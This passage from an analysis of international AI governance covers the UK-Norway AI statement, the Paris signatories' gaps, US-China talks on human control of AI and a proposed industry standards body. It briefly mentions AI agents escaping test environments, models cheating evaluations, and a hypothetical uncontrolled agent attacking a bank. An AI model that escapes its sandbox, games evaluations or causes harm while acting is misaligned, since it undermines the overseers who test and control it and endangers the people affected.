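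Norway, which was not a founding member of the network, has started to look elsewhere for expertise. On 12 November it signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) with Britain. Britain's AI Security Institute and AI Norway, a national hub for responsible AI, will share good practice on security and testing, and exchange knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The statement creates no legal obligations and depends on available resources. Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026) reports that a more detailed memorandum of understanding should follow. Agreements like this could help a small country build an institute whose results others would accept, but testing methods could differ slightly if countries make many separate agreements.

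### Who signed and who builds frontier models

The United States and China have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, and neither government signed either declaration. The signatories can regulate what companies sell in their countries, but few frontier models are developed there.

Company signatures partly make up for the US government's absence from the Paris call. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to disclose risks and install shutdown mechanisms. Google and Meta did not sign, as Scott reports, and no Chinese developer appears on either list. Google did sign the European code, which partly offsets its absence, but Meta refused that as well.

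Britain's later signature may help with Google, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The British government could ask the company to follow the common framework or require it to through a new law. Google could reply that much of its computing power and its parent company are in the United States. A law covering DeepMind's British staff might also encourage Google to move some work abroad.

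OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises also depend partly on Washington. The US government showed in June that it could use export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw models. It might also stop an American developer from giving foreign evaluators access to a model or sharing details of a security weakness. The Paris governments would be in a stronger position if they agreed in advance with the companies and American officials what information they could receive after an incident.

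The gap left by Chinese developers is harder to close. Their open models are available in every country that signed, but none of them has promised to disclose risks to the group. The signatories' institutes could test these models after release without the developers' help and warn users, but by then it would be too late to prevent the release.

### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their own AI talks during the same months. After a September summit, the US government announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

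Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

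China's phrase closely resembles the Call for Control, whose signatories want AI to remain under human direction, oversight and control. The two governments could accept this principle much more easily than the requests that follow it, especially the request for independent evaluators with access to companies' models. Without a test or a common definition, each government can decide for itself whether its AI is under control.

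The incident channel could work well alongside the Paris call. If an American company lost control of an agent that then attacked a Chinese bank, a quick message from Washington could stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. But the channel would not warn Kenya or Norway about the same agent. If the Paris signatories developed a good way of classifying incidents, the United States and China could use it in their messages without joining the group, and either could pass warnings on to other countries.

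The talks are more likely to compete with a coalition on standards. If the United States and China agreed on thresholds for dangerous models, developers would have a strong reason to follow those and ignore any others. The coalition might still welcome the agreement, because it would cover most of the world's frontier models. But smaller countries would have had no say in it, and the two governments might focus on threats to each other and neglect other questions, such as whether safeguards work in African languages.

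### The standards body planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

In September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were considering a self-regulatory body to set AI safety standards, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Companies in such a body write the rules for their own industry and usually check one another's compliance.

The companies' engineers know things that governments don't, such as how agents escape from test environments and which evaluations a model can cheat. The companies could also agree on a technical method faster than 30 governments could. The body would include Google, which did not sign the Paris call.

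They also have a conflict of interest, because all three companies would be subject to the standards and would benefit from tests that they could pass easily but a smaller competitor could not afford. The Canadian developer Cohere had already objected that month to letting a few Silicon Valley companies set the rules. Chinese developers would have little reason to trust a body run by their American rivals.

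Finance has a partial solution. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation, writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine them, but the federal Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and must approve most changes to its rules. An AI standards body could work similarly if a public authority could reject weak tests, see the full results and investigate complaints. No country in the Paris group yet has an authority that does all this for an industry body on frontier AI.

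The Paris signatories left room for such an arrangement when they promised to comply with standards that national authorities had "established or recognized". A government could recognise the companies' standards instead of writing its own. This could save years of work if its experts had tested the standards and could demand changes. Without that scrutiny, the companies would in effect be regulating themselves, and the government's approval would make weak tests look more reliable than they were.

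The three companies may also give priority to the American accord of September, which requires minimum standards for companies' internal controls by 31 January 2027. The Paris signatories have set no date for their framework. If the companies write standards to meet the American deadline, the coalition will probably have to decide whether to adopt an American industry standard or ask developers to meet a second one.
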